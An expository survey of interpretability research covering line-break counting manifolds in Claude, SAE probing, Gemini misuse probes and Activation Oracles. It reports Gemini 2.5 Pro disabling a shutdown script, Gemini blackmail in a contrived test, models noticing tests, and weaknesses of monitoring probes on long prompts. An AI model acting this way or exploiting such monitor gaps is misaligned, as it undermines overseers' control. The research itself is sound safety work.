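Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a task that other researchers had already partly explained. GPT-2 has to finish "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The graph led to features that promote larger numbers, as expected, but some of them responded very little to the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war began in a year ending in 90. A graph therefore provides hypotheses that researchers still have to test on the model itself.

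### How Claude counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues used such a graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, and the current line is 42 characters long and ends with "also called". Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break.

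People can see how much room is left on a line, but a language model receives only tokens, with no label for how many characters each contains. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude was predicting the breaks with high probability at every width.

In the graph for the aluminum example, features for the previous line's width and the current position activate features for the distance to the limit. These combine with features for the planned next word to predict the line break. The researchers averaged each feature's activity at every character count and found ten features that together cover the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider further along the line, much as people judge large quantities less precisely than small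 ones.

When the researchers averaged Claude's activations for each of the 150 character counts, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six principal components hold 95% of the variance among the averages, and in the first three the curve looks like a helix. The ten features sit at intervals along it, usually with two active at a time, and mixing neighbouring features reproduces the points between them. A linear probe after layer 1 still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so the success of a linear probe doesn't show that Claude stores the count along a straight line.

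A curve folded into a few dimensions is a compromise between two other ways of representing 150 counts. A straight line would have to be very long to keep the counts distinguishable, and large activations cause problems in a transformer. Giving every count its own dimension would waste space. The folds leave ripples, so some distant counts are more alike than nearer ones. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced these ripples in a physical simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

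### Rotating one curve onto another

The bends in the curve also help Claude compare the current character count with the line width. An attention head computes how much to attend to an earlier token by multiplying vectors from the two tokens and adding up the products. If the count and the width each lay on a straight line, this sum would grow as either one grew, with no peak where they matched. With curves, the head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

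The study found heads that do this and calls them boundary heads. The token for the last line break carries the width of the line before it. When the current count is just below that width, the vectors for the count and the width align, and the head attends strongly to the line break. The same rotation works for any width.

The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. One head that the researchers examined responds about equally when 5 characters are left in the line and when 17 are left. Claude uses several heads whose responses peak at different distances, and their combined output distinguishes all the values in the range.

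Near the end of the network, Claude represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at identifying where line breaks occur, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from the simplified boundary and some from Claude's uncertainty about the next word.

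The curve comes from many heads working together. In layer 0, five heads each make a rough estimate of the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct it for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but their sum is curved. These five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

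### Ablations and visual illusions

Gurnee and colleagues removed the main directions of the curve from one early layer. This greatly increased Claude's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six main components changed whether Claude started a new line.

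The researchers also tested a prediction about how the heads would fail. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list code changes. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it as well as to the real line break, and Claude no longer predicted the break correctly. The researchers compare this to a visual illusion in which a misleading cue makes a line look longer or shorter than it is.

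They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break from 0.79 but left it the most likely prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a failure caused by "@@" would be hard to guess from Claude's behaviour alone. But the illusion tests and the finer interventions rely heavily on one example sentence, and the study doesn't explain how Claude determines the line width when earlier lines have different lengths.

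### Influence or coincidence

The line-break study has closer links to Tegmark's group than any other company paper considered so far, except Michaud's own work at Goodfire. Gurnee had worked on the circles. Tegmark co-wrote eight of the study's 79 references, three of them with Gurnee. Michaud and his Goodfire co-author Tom McGrath commented on a draft.

Most of the eight appear only in lists of related work. The truth study, for instance, is cited among several papers on the geometry of various topics. Gurnee and colleagues cite the addition paper more specifically, reporting that they "similarly observe helical representations". They cite Engels and colleagues, along with three other works, for the basic idea of a multidimensional feature.

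Gurnee and colleagues mention the quanta paper twice. When they introduce the task, they note that line breaks in fixed-width text formed one of that paper's clusters. They may have got the task from there, but they don't say so. They say they chose it because line breaks are common in training data and models handle them well.

Gurnee and colleagues engage most directly with the paper Michaud wrote at Goodfire, which warned that a larger SAE might keep adding entries for the same curve instead of finding new features. They compared feature dictionaries of three sizes, and each divided the character-count curve in nearly the same way. They concluded that the problem doesn't seem to arise here, although some features did split according to line width.

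Anthropic also had earlier work to draw on. Chris Olah and Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the line-break study, had published a note on feature manifolds in 2023, a year before the paper on circles. Engels and colleagues cited speculation about such manifolds in another Anthropic paper from 2023, so the idea had reached MIT from Anthropic before Gurnee brought his experience from MIT to Anthropic.

Olah's even older work on image models covers curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to curved edges at a particular orientation and together cover every orientation. Gurnee and colleagues compare their ten features to these detectors and to place cells, neurons in animals' brains that are active at particular locations. Olah had predicted that such families would form rippled curves, and Liv Gorton, Michaud's other co-author at Goodfire, later found these curves in an image model.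 Gurnee and colleagues describe a paper by Alexander Modell and two others, in which Tegmark's group had no part, as perhaps the most relevant recent work.

The shapes themselves are weak evidence of influence. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary text can produce the circle of months, the curve of years and the map of cities. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, and the researchers proved that this symmetry produces such shapes in word embeddings. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Two teams could therefore easily find the same circle independently. The proof concerns words, so it doesn't directly cover character counts, but the ripples in the simulation suggest that a curve is also a natural solution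 there.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the line-breaking task with probes and interventions alone, partly to test whether features were worth the effort. They made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities, such as a blend of current position and line width. The features were also confusing at first, and the researchers learned which probes to train only after testing the features on text with known line widths.

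The map and truth studies start with a quantity and fit a probe to it. That approach failed in the line-break study until Anthropic's own tools had identified the quantities. The paper on circles is a closer match because it also started with learned features and then looked for a shape. However, it grouped features by direction, while the line-break study grouped them by their activity at each count. For their interventions, Kantamneni and Tegmark explicitly followed Engels and colleagues in inserting an idealised shape into the model, whereas the line-break study inserted averages of real activations.

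Gurnee almost certainly brought ideas from the MIT work to the study, and the citations confirm that the team knew the main papers. But Olah's earlier work could have led Anthropic to the same curve without Gurnee, and none of the published documents record who suggested looking for one. In 2026, Gurnee, Ameisen and Jacob Dunefsky published a study of how language models count down and found circuitry similar to that for line breaks.

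### The counting curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have looked for the curve in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested how well several model families predicted the line breaks. Gemma 2 models predicted 71% to 78% of them, Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, and GPT-2 models predicted at most 19.7%. The largest GPT-2 model is several times the size of Pythia-410m, so training data probably matters more than size here.

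Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, studied Llama 3.1 8B at Goodfire with widths of up to 300 characters. The two replications agree fairly well on Llama, although their probes used different text:

| Model | Study | Layer | Probe R² | Variance held by main components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gurnee and colleagues | 1 (probe), 2 (variance) | 0.985 | 95% in six |
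| Llama 3.1 8B | Sinii and Balagansky | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% in three |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Todd and colleagues | 5 | 0.86 | 96.8% in three |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sinii and Balagansky | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% in three |
| Qwen3 8B | Sinii and Balagansky | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% in three |
| GPT-2 | Sinii and Balagansky | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% in three |

The open models' curves are simpler than Claude's and appear in later layers. Sinii and Balagansky found that the curve in Llama takes about 155 characters to complete one turn. Their lines were only 150 characters long, so what they call a helix falls just short of a full turn. They also found SAE features that peak at particular positions, as in Claude, though the automatic labels often didn't reflect the link to position.

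Todd and colleagues' replication included interventions, which T-Tech's did not. When they removed the three main components from Llama's layer 5, its line breaks landed much further from the right place, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. This confirms part of Anthropic's finding in a model that anyone can check, but neither replication reconstructed the boundary heads or the rest of the mechanism.

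*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) looked for similar curves in four other tasks, which were tracking bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. In Gemma and Qwen models, clean one-dimensional curves appeared when the quantity could be computed from the token itself. Quantities that require information from several positions had more complicated or incoherent shapes. Character count doesn't fit this pattern, because it depends on every token since the last line break and still forms a clean curve in Claude.

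The same study found attention heads that twist the curves, by an amount that depends on the model. For indentation, the twisting was four to ten times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models. One of the bracket results is doubtful because the probe scored 99% on its training data but only 53% to 57% on new data.

### Finding and using curves

The method Engels and colleagues used to find circles may miss many other shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs tend to represent a curve in a mixed way, with a few entries covering the whole curve and many covering small pieces of it, which makes the pieces hard to recognise as parts of one shape. Entries for the same curve also don't always point in similar directions, so grouping them by direction can fail.

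This may partly explain why the MIT group found so few circles. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped entries by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets. The method recovered known curves and found some new ones.

They also moved activations along a curve, for example from the average activation for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. Adjusting a single SAE entry can push the activation off the curve, which may be why this kind of steering often works badly. Sarfati and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, moving activations along a curved surface to change a model's running estimate of the average of a series of numbers.

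Todd and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to Llama and trained them only to bring its representations of character counts closer to an ideal helix, not to produce correct line breaks. The average error still fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. In month arithmetic, applying the same approach to the base-10 dials that Feucht and colleagues had found raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training.

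A further test complicated this apparently strong evidence that the model uses these shapes. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix alone into the original model, the line-break error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying the improved dials for months raised accuracy by one percentage point. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from other changes that training made. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most on the month task recovered most of the improvement, but nobody has yet worked out what those directions represent.

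## Testing sparse autoencoders and building probes for Gemini

Engels found the circles in GPT-2 by searching the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Gurnee and his colleagues used similar dictionaries to find the counting curve in Claude. Those discoveries don't show that SAEs are better than simpler tools at practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this by training probes, a task on which they could measure whether SAEs did better.

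Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reproduce activations. A better score on a real task would be more convincing. Kantamneni and Engels had reason to expect one, because if an SAE's entries match concepts, a probe needs only a few of them, which should help when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable.

### 113 tasks and four handicaps

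The team gathered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. They ran each prompt through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and saved the activation at the last token.

An ordinary probe works directly on that activation. For an SAE probe, the researchers passed the activation through an SAE from Gemma Scope. They kept the 16 or 128 entries whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They scored every probe by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

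Trying SAEs of many sizes on 113 test sets will produce some wins by luck, which can bias the comparison in their favour. The researchers therefore chose methods without looking at the test data, as a practitioner would have to. They started with five ordinary methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data and recorded its score on the test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options.

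They called this the "quiver of arrows" test, and the change in the test score measures how much the added method helps. The change can be negative, because a method that does well in validation may do poorly on the test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score. This was not very surprising, since an SAE has little to add when the dataset is good. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways.

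| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | Quiver of arrows | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test prompts translated, reworded or harder, on 8 tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

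The quiver test works only if the validation data resembles the test data. Wrong labels and shifted data break that assumption, so the last two rows use a direct comparison.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single SAE entry, labelled as covering mentions of living rooms, did this with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the entry responded most strongly to English and not at all to French, so it mostly tracked the English phrase rather than the concept in its label.

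### A stronger baseline

SAEs looked more promising for finding faults in datasets. One entry that responded to ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. The researchers then relabeled 1,000 of the sentences by majority vote of three language models, and 25% of the original labels differed from the result. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, another entry separated the two largely by punctuation, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

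In both cases, logistic regression led to the same discovery once the researchers thought to look. The SAE's one remaining advantage was on the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, where its single grammar entry was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. They used one dataset, and they took each entry's highest value anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which an SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. To make the contest fairer, the researchers built an ordinary probe that can also draw on the whole prompt:

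score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + …

aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / (exp(q·x₁) + exp(q·x₂) + …)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The probe learns a vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a vector v, which determines what counts as evidence. It is called an attention probe, after the attention heads in a transformer. Adding it to the baselines lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%. Engels ran these experiments, and the probe became more important at Google DeepMind than the SAE results it was built to check.

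The team also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs seemed slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post accompanying the paper, the researchers called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

It is debatable how much this study shows about SAEs in general. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues concede much the same when discussing limitations. The study is strong evidence against using these SAEs to classify text when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence about whether the dictionary entries are real concepts.

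### Results on other tasks

In March 2025, a month after the probing study appeared, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published their own test. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. The SAE probes did worse than linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute.

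Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had used SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue in its training data. In their method, SHIFT, a person looks through the SAE features that the classifier depends on, judges which are irrelevant to the task, and switches those off. In their test, the cue was gender, and the classifier generalized better without it. The method needs no labelled examples of the cue. But the evidence is fairly thin because it comes from one detailed example, and Marks later noted that simply deleting gendered words from the text also does well on this task.

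The best counterexample to the probing study is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), whose authors include Michaud's collaborators Gorton and McGrath. It describes a filter for personal data in messages to the Japanese company Rakuten's AI agents. The filter labels individual tokens as part of a name, address, phone number or email address. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained it only on synthetic messages, so it had to work on real messages without having been trained on any.

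Goodfire ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and compared SAE probes with ordinary probes, including attention probes. The SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than the ordinary probes did, and Rakuten deployed them. On F1, a score that combines missed items and false alarms, the SAE probe on Llama's activations reached 96%, while Llama itself scored 51% when Goodfire asked it to find the data. Larger language models could match the probe but cost 10 to 500 times as much.

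Goodfire was surprised by the result and offered several explanations. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies, the task concerned tokens rather than whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. On English text alone, the ordinary probes did better. The SAE probe was the best of the probes overall, but a small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task equalled it on one measure of detection and beat it on another.

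| Study | Task | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Classify whole prompts, with labelled examples | No consistent gain over ordinary probes |
| Smith and colleagues | Detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts | Worse than linear probes |
| Marks and colleagues | Remove an unwanted cue from a classifier | Helped, in one main example |
| Goodfire | Find personal data in English and Japanese messages | Better than other probes, except on English alone |

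### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Smith and colleagues announced that their team was lowering the priority of fundamental SAE research "as a result of this and parallel work". In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the team had also stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a measurable version of it in today's models (a "proxy task"), and tries the simplest methods first. Introducing an interview with Nanda, who leads the team, Wiblin summed up the news as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

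The team gives two main reasons. First, models now behave in ways that safety researchers had only imagined, such as detecting that they are being tested, so researchers have more to study directly. Second, the team was disappointed by progress towards full understanding. Larger SAEs keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed, and their reconstructions still contain large errors. Networks can also compensate when a researcher disables one of their parts, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret.

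In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems. The researchers investigated by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations. They found that it was confused by conflicting instructions, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

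SAEs are the post's main example of wasted effort. Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving their reconstruction scores and says it learned far more once it tried them on tasks. The first lesson it lists is that SAE probes mostly failed to generalize better than ordinary ones, as both Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues had found. The MIT probing study probably contributed to the change of direction, but it doesn't seem to have been decisive, because the team also had its own negative result on harmful intent and poor results on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both probing projects, so the company's own researchers helped produce the MIT result.

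The new approach fits rather poorly with how Tegmark's group works. The post leaves toy models and very small language models off its list of good places to explore because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models, and it calls for stronger justification for projects that use them.

Several people objected in the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest steps, so anyone who thinks modest steps can reduce the risk should prefer them. A long-standing critic of the field, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems, thought the outcome had been foreseeable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later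 essay, also accepts that pursuing full understanding is slow and uncertain, with no payoff anyone can specify, but argues that it is a mistake to judge interpretability by a chosen metric instead.

The team accepts much of this. It says undirected science may well produce the biggest breakthroughs, and that its members disagree about how much of it to do. It also praises Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which explores first and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. It accepts, with a "maybe", that it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering. But it argues that the next researcher to enter the field would do more good by working on a practical problem.

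The line-breaking study is perhaps a better argument for ambitious work, because Gurnee and colleagues used learned features to identify which quantities to probe for. Google DeepMind agrees that SAEs are good for finding things researchers didn't expect. In December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2*, a new collection of SAEs, for outside researchers.

### Why long prompts broke the probes

Probes suited the new approach well because they are simple, take little compute and are easy to test. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe building probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes a user's prompt. These requests look a lot like ordinary security work, so a monitor can easily block legitimate users.

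A second language model could check every prompt, but if it were as capable as the first, it might double the cost of the service. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations that Gemini already computes. Existing probes worked reasonably well on short prompts like those in their training data, but they failed on long prompts of up to about a million tokens.

A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens gives little weight to a short harmful request in a long input. If the request takes up 100 tokens out of 900,000, it contributes about 0.01% of the average. An attention probe can reduce this problem by giving important tokens more weight, but ordinary tokens can still largely determine the score when there are enough of them. If each token of the request gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request gets 99.7% of the total weight among 900 ordinary tokens,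 but only 25% among 900,000.

The researchers first tried replacing the weighted average with a maximum. This design, called MultiMax, has several heads that each detect a different kind of evidence, and it adds up the highest score that each head gives to any token. Length no longer dilutes the signal, but a stray high score becomes more likely in a prompt of a million tokens. They selected a compromise that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest of these averages. A single odd token is then less likely to trigger the probe, and a short harmful passage still stands out.

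| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, with windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitor | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
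| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. So an error of 2.64% doesn't mean that the probe misses 2.64% of attacks. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed 8.6% of plain, short attack prompts.

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solves the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The windowed probe performs almost as well after training only on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best in validation. Choosing a better design improved the results about 13 times as much as choosing a better starting point typically did.

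### Cost and accuracy against a language model

The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. Kramár and colleagues sometimes say their best probes outperform the language models, but their main table puts Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro slightly ahead of every probe. The results better support their more modest claim that performance is comparable.

Combining the probe with Flash works best. The probe clears prompts that score low and flags those that score high, and Flash decides the cases in between. When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone. Some combinations beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap substantially, so the savings are more certain than the gain in accuracy. None of the monitors is secure against a determined attacker, and the researchers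 say their new designs do little to change that.

Google DeepMind has since used these findings to deploy probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the probes as a complex change that touched many parts of the company's systems.

The attention probe is the clearest case so far of a company using a method from the MIT group in a product. Kramár and colleagues credit its single-head form to Kantamneni and colleagues, and Engels worked on both papers. Kramár and colleagues also used it as the starting point for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs automatically, and AlphaEvolve produced a probe about as good as the selected one. But Engels and Kantamneni had developed the attention probe in a MATS project that Nanda led, so Google DeepMind was involved from the start. Other groups contributed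 the version with several heads and the idea of taking the highest average over a window.

### From probes to post-training

Engels's later projects at Google DeepMind focus less on finding features. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked whether people can follow a model that doesn't write its reasoning one token at a time. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. Between revisions, it passes along vectors that people can't read directly. If those vectors count as hidden, the model can do up to 28.6 times as much hidden sequential computation as the matching Gemma 4 model.

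The researchers then restricted each vector to information about the eight most likely tokens at its position, and the model did just as well on benchmarks. If the restricted vectors count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. DiffusionGemma's outputs were also about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's. The result depends on how this particular model was built, and Engels and colleagues warn that later designs could be harder to read.

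His work on post-training is part of what Google DeepMind calls Deep Alignment. According to Shah and Farquhar, the safety team used to avoid Gemini's everyday problems because they seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team now expects the first AI systems that greatly speed up AI research to resemble current models, so improvements in Gemini's behavior may carry over to them.

The first question was which stage of training to change. After pretraining on text, Gemini goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for good answers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, cheating on programming tasks and 50,000 anonymized user prompts.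 The two versions of each model behaved very similarly, which the team had not expected.

One reader pointed out that this doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining, because the team reported no results for models with pretraining alone. Another reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might just be weak. Google DeepMind limits the claim to current Gemini models.

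Measurements on another family, the open OLMo 3 models, agree only in part. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe answers on one benchmark from 39.0% to 3.0%, and that the share was 3.9% in the finished chat model. On a second benchmark, fine-tuning cut the share from 35.4% to 4.8%, but later stages roughly doubled it to 9.8%.

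Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) investigates why deleting bad examples from fine-tuning data often works poorly as a remedy for bad behaviour. The team studied three Gemini behaviours: expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data, changing only the source of the answers. The model doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did both less when trained on OLMo's original answers. These two habits came largely from the "teacher" model that wrote the answers, while distress depended more on the choice of prompts. The result also complicates the finding about training stages,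 since a teacher may have acquired a habit through reinforcement learning before passing it on through fine-tuning.

The team then looked for the answers responsible for these behaviors. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. The doubts about the date went away when the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's, but not when they deleted the prompts. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. Apparently, Gemini's other answers are enough to teach the model these behaviors after the prompts are deleted, whereas OLMo's answers teach it to do something else.

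Google DeepMind compares this method to activation patching, the kind of causal intervention Marks and Tegmark used when they swapped Toronto's activations for Chicago's. Here the researchers swap training examples between two models' training runs and measure the resulting behaviour. They call the findings preliminary and still can't say what in the remaining answers passes the habits on.

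## Translating activations into text at Anthropic

Kantamneni described activations with formulas and probe scores at MIT. At Anthropic, he has helped to build two tools that describe them in ordinary sentences. An Activation Oracle answers a researcher's questions about an activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of the activation without being given a question. Anthropic has used NLAs in alignment audits of its Claude models. These audits check a model for unintended goals or behaviour, often before its release.

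### Asking questions about an activation

Linear probes need labelled examples and a new probe for every property. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to replace them all with one language model that takes any question about activations. Karvonen did the work as a MATS fellow, with Marks as one of two senior advisers. Kantamneni, a co-author, already listed Anthropic as his affiliation, so he had probably moved there by the end of 2025. The basic idea came from Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, who had trained models to answer a narrower range of questions about activations.

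The oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model under study. Suppose the target has just read a film review. The researchers record its activation v and give the oracle a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which the first question mark holds a place for v. In an early layer, they add v to the oracle's own activation h at that position, after rescaling v to the length of h:

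h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The oracle then processes that position like any other token and writes its answer.

It learns to do this from about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, it predicts the words just before or after the point where the activation came from, which requires no labels. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, including the true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's truth study. The other 64,000 are mostly about the target's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. Training took about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

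The main tests used models with planted secrets. Researchers had trained some of them to play Taboo, giving hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from a prompt that didn't contain the word and asked the oracle what the word was. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%, but prompting the model to reveal its secret worked better than either method.

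These results are impressive because the oracle had never trained on activations from the altered models. But Anthropic points out in its summary of the work that an oracle may also be capable enough to make inferences the target model did not. For example, a target model might have represented several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. The oracle could infer this from the clues and report it as something the target had represented. A linear probe is less able to make such inferences.

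### Reading the model or reading the text

Much of an oracle's training is recovering nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as any chatbot with the transcript could. Arya Jakkli and colleagues called this problem text inversion. They tested the released Qwen oracles in a MATS project under Nanda and Rajamanoharan. The project led to a 2026 ICML paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*.

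In one experiment, they gave the target two versions of each problem. A problem about a swimming pool, for example, gave either the pool's length and width or only its floor area. They made the same neutral phrase appear in both solutions and gave the oracle the activations from that phrase. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. When they asked which number the target was about to give for an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12.

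Jakkli and colleagues report in their longer account that nearly half of the oracle's answers about the target's reasoning were too generic to be useful. The oracle was also poor at detecting when Qwen had changed its answer to please a user, with an AUC of 0.60. A simple probe reached 0.77, but they scored the probe on its own training examples. The oracle was much better at detecting a faint push towards pirate talk, which it picked up before the target's text visibly changed. This may help explain the good results on planted secrets, since fine-tuning a model for one narrow purpose can shift its activations in a similarly consistent way.

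Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blamed some of the poor results on scoring. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy can be at chance even when their confidence in "No" is informative. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. The scoring problem doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, though from only about 20 solutions.

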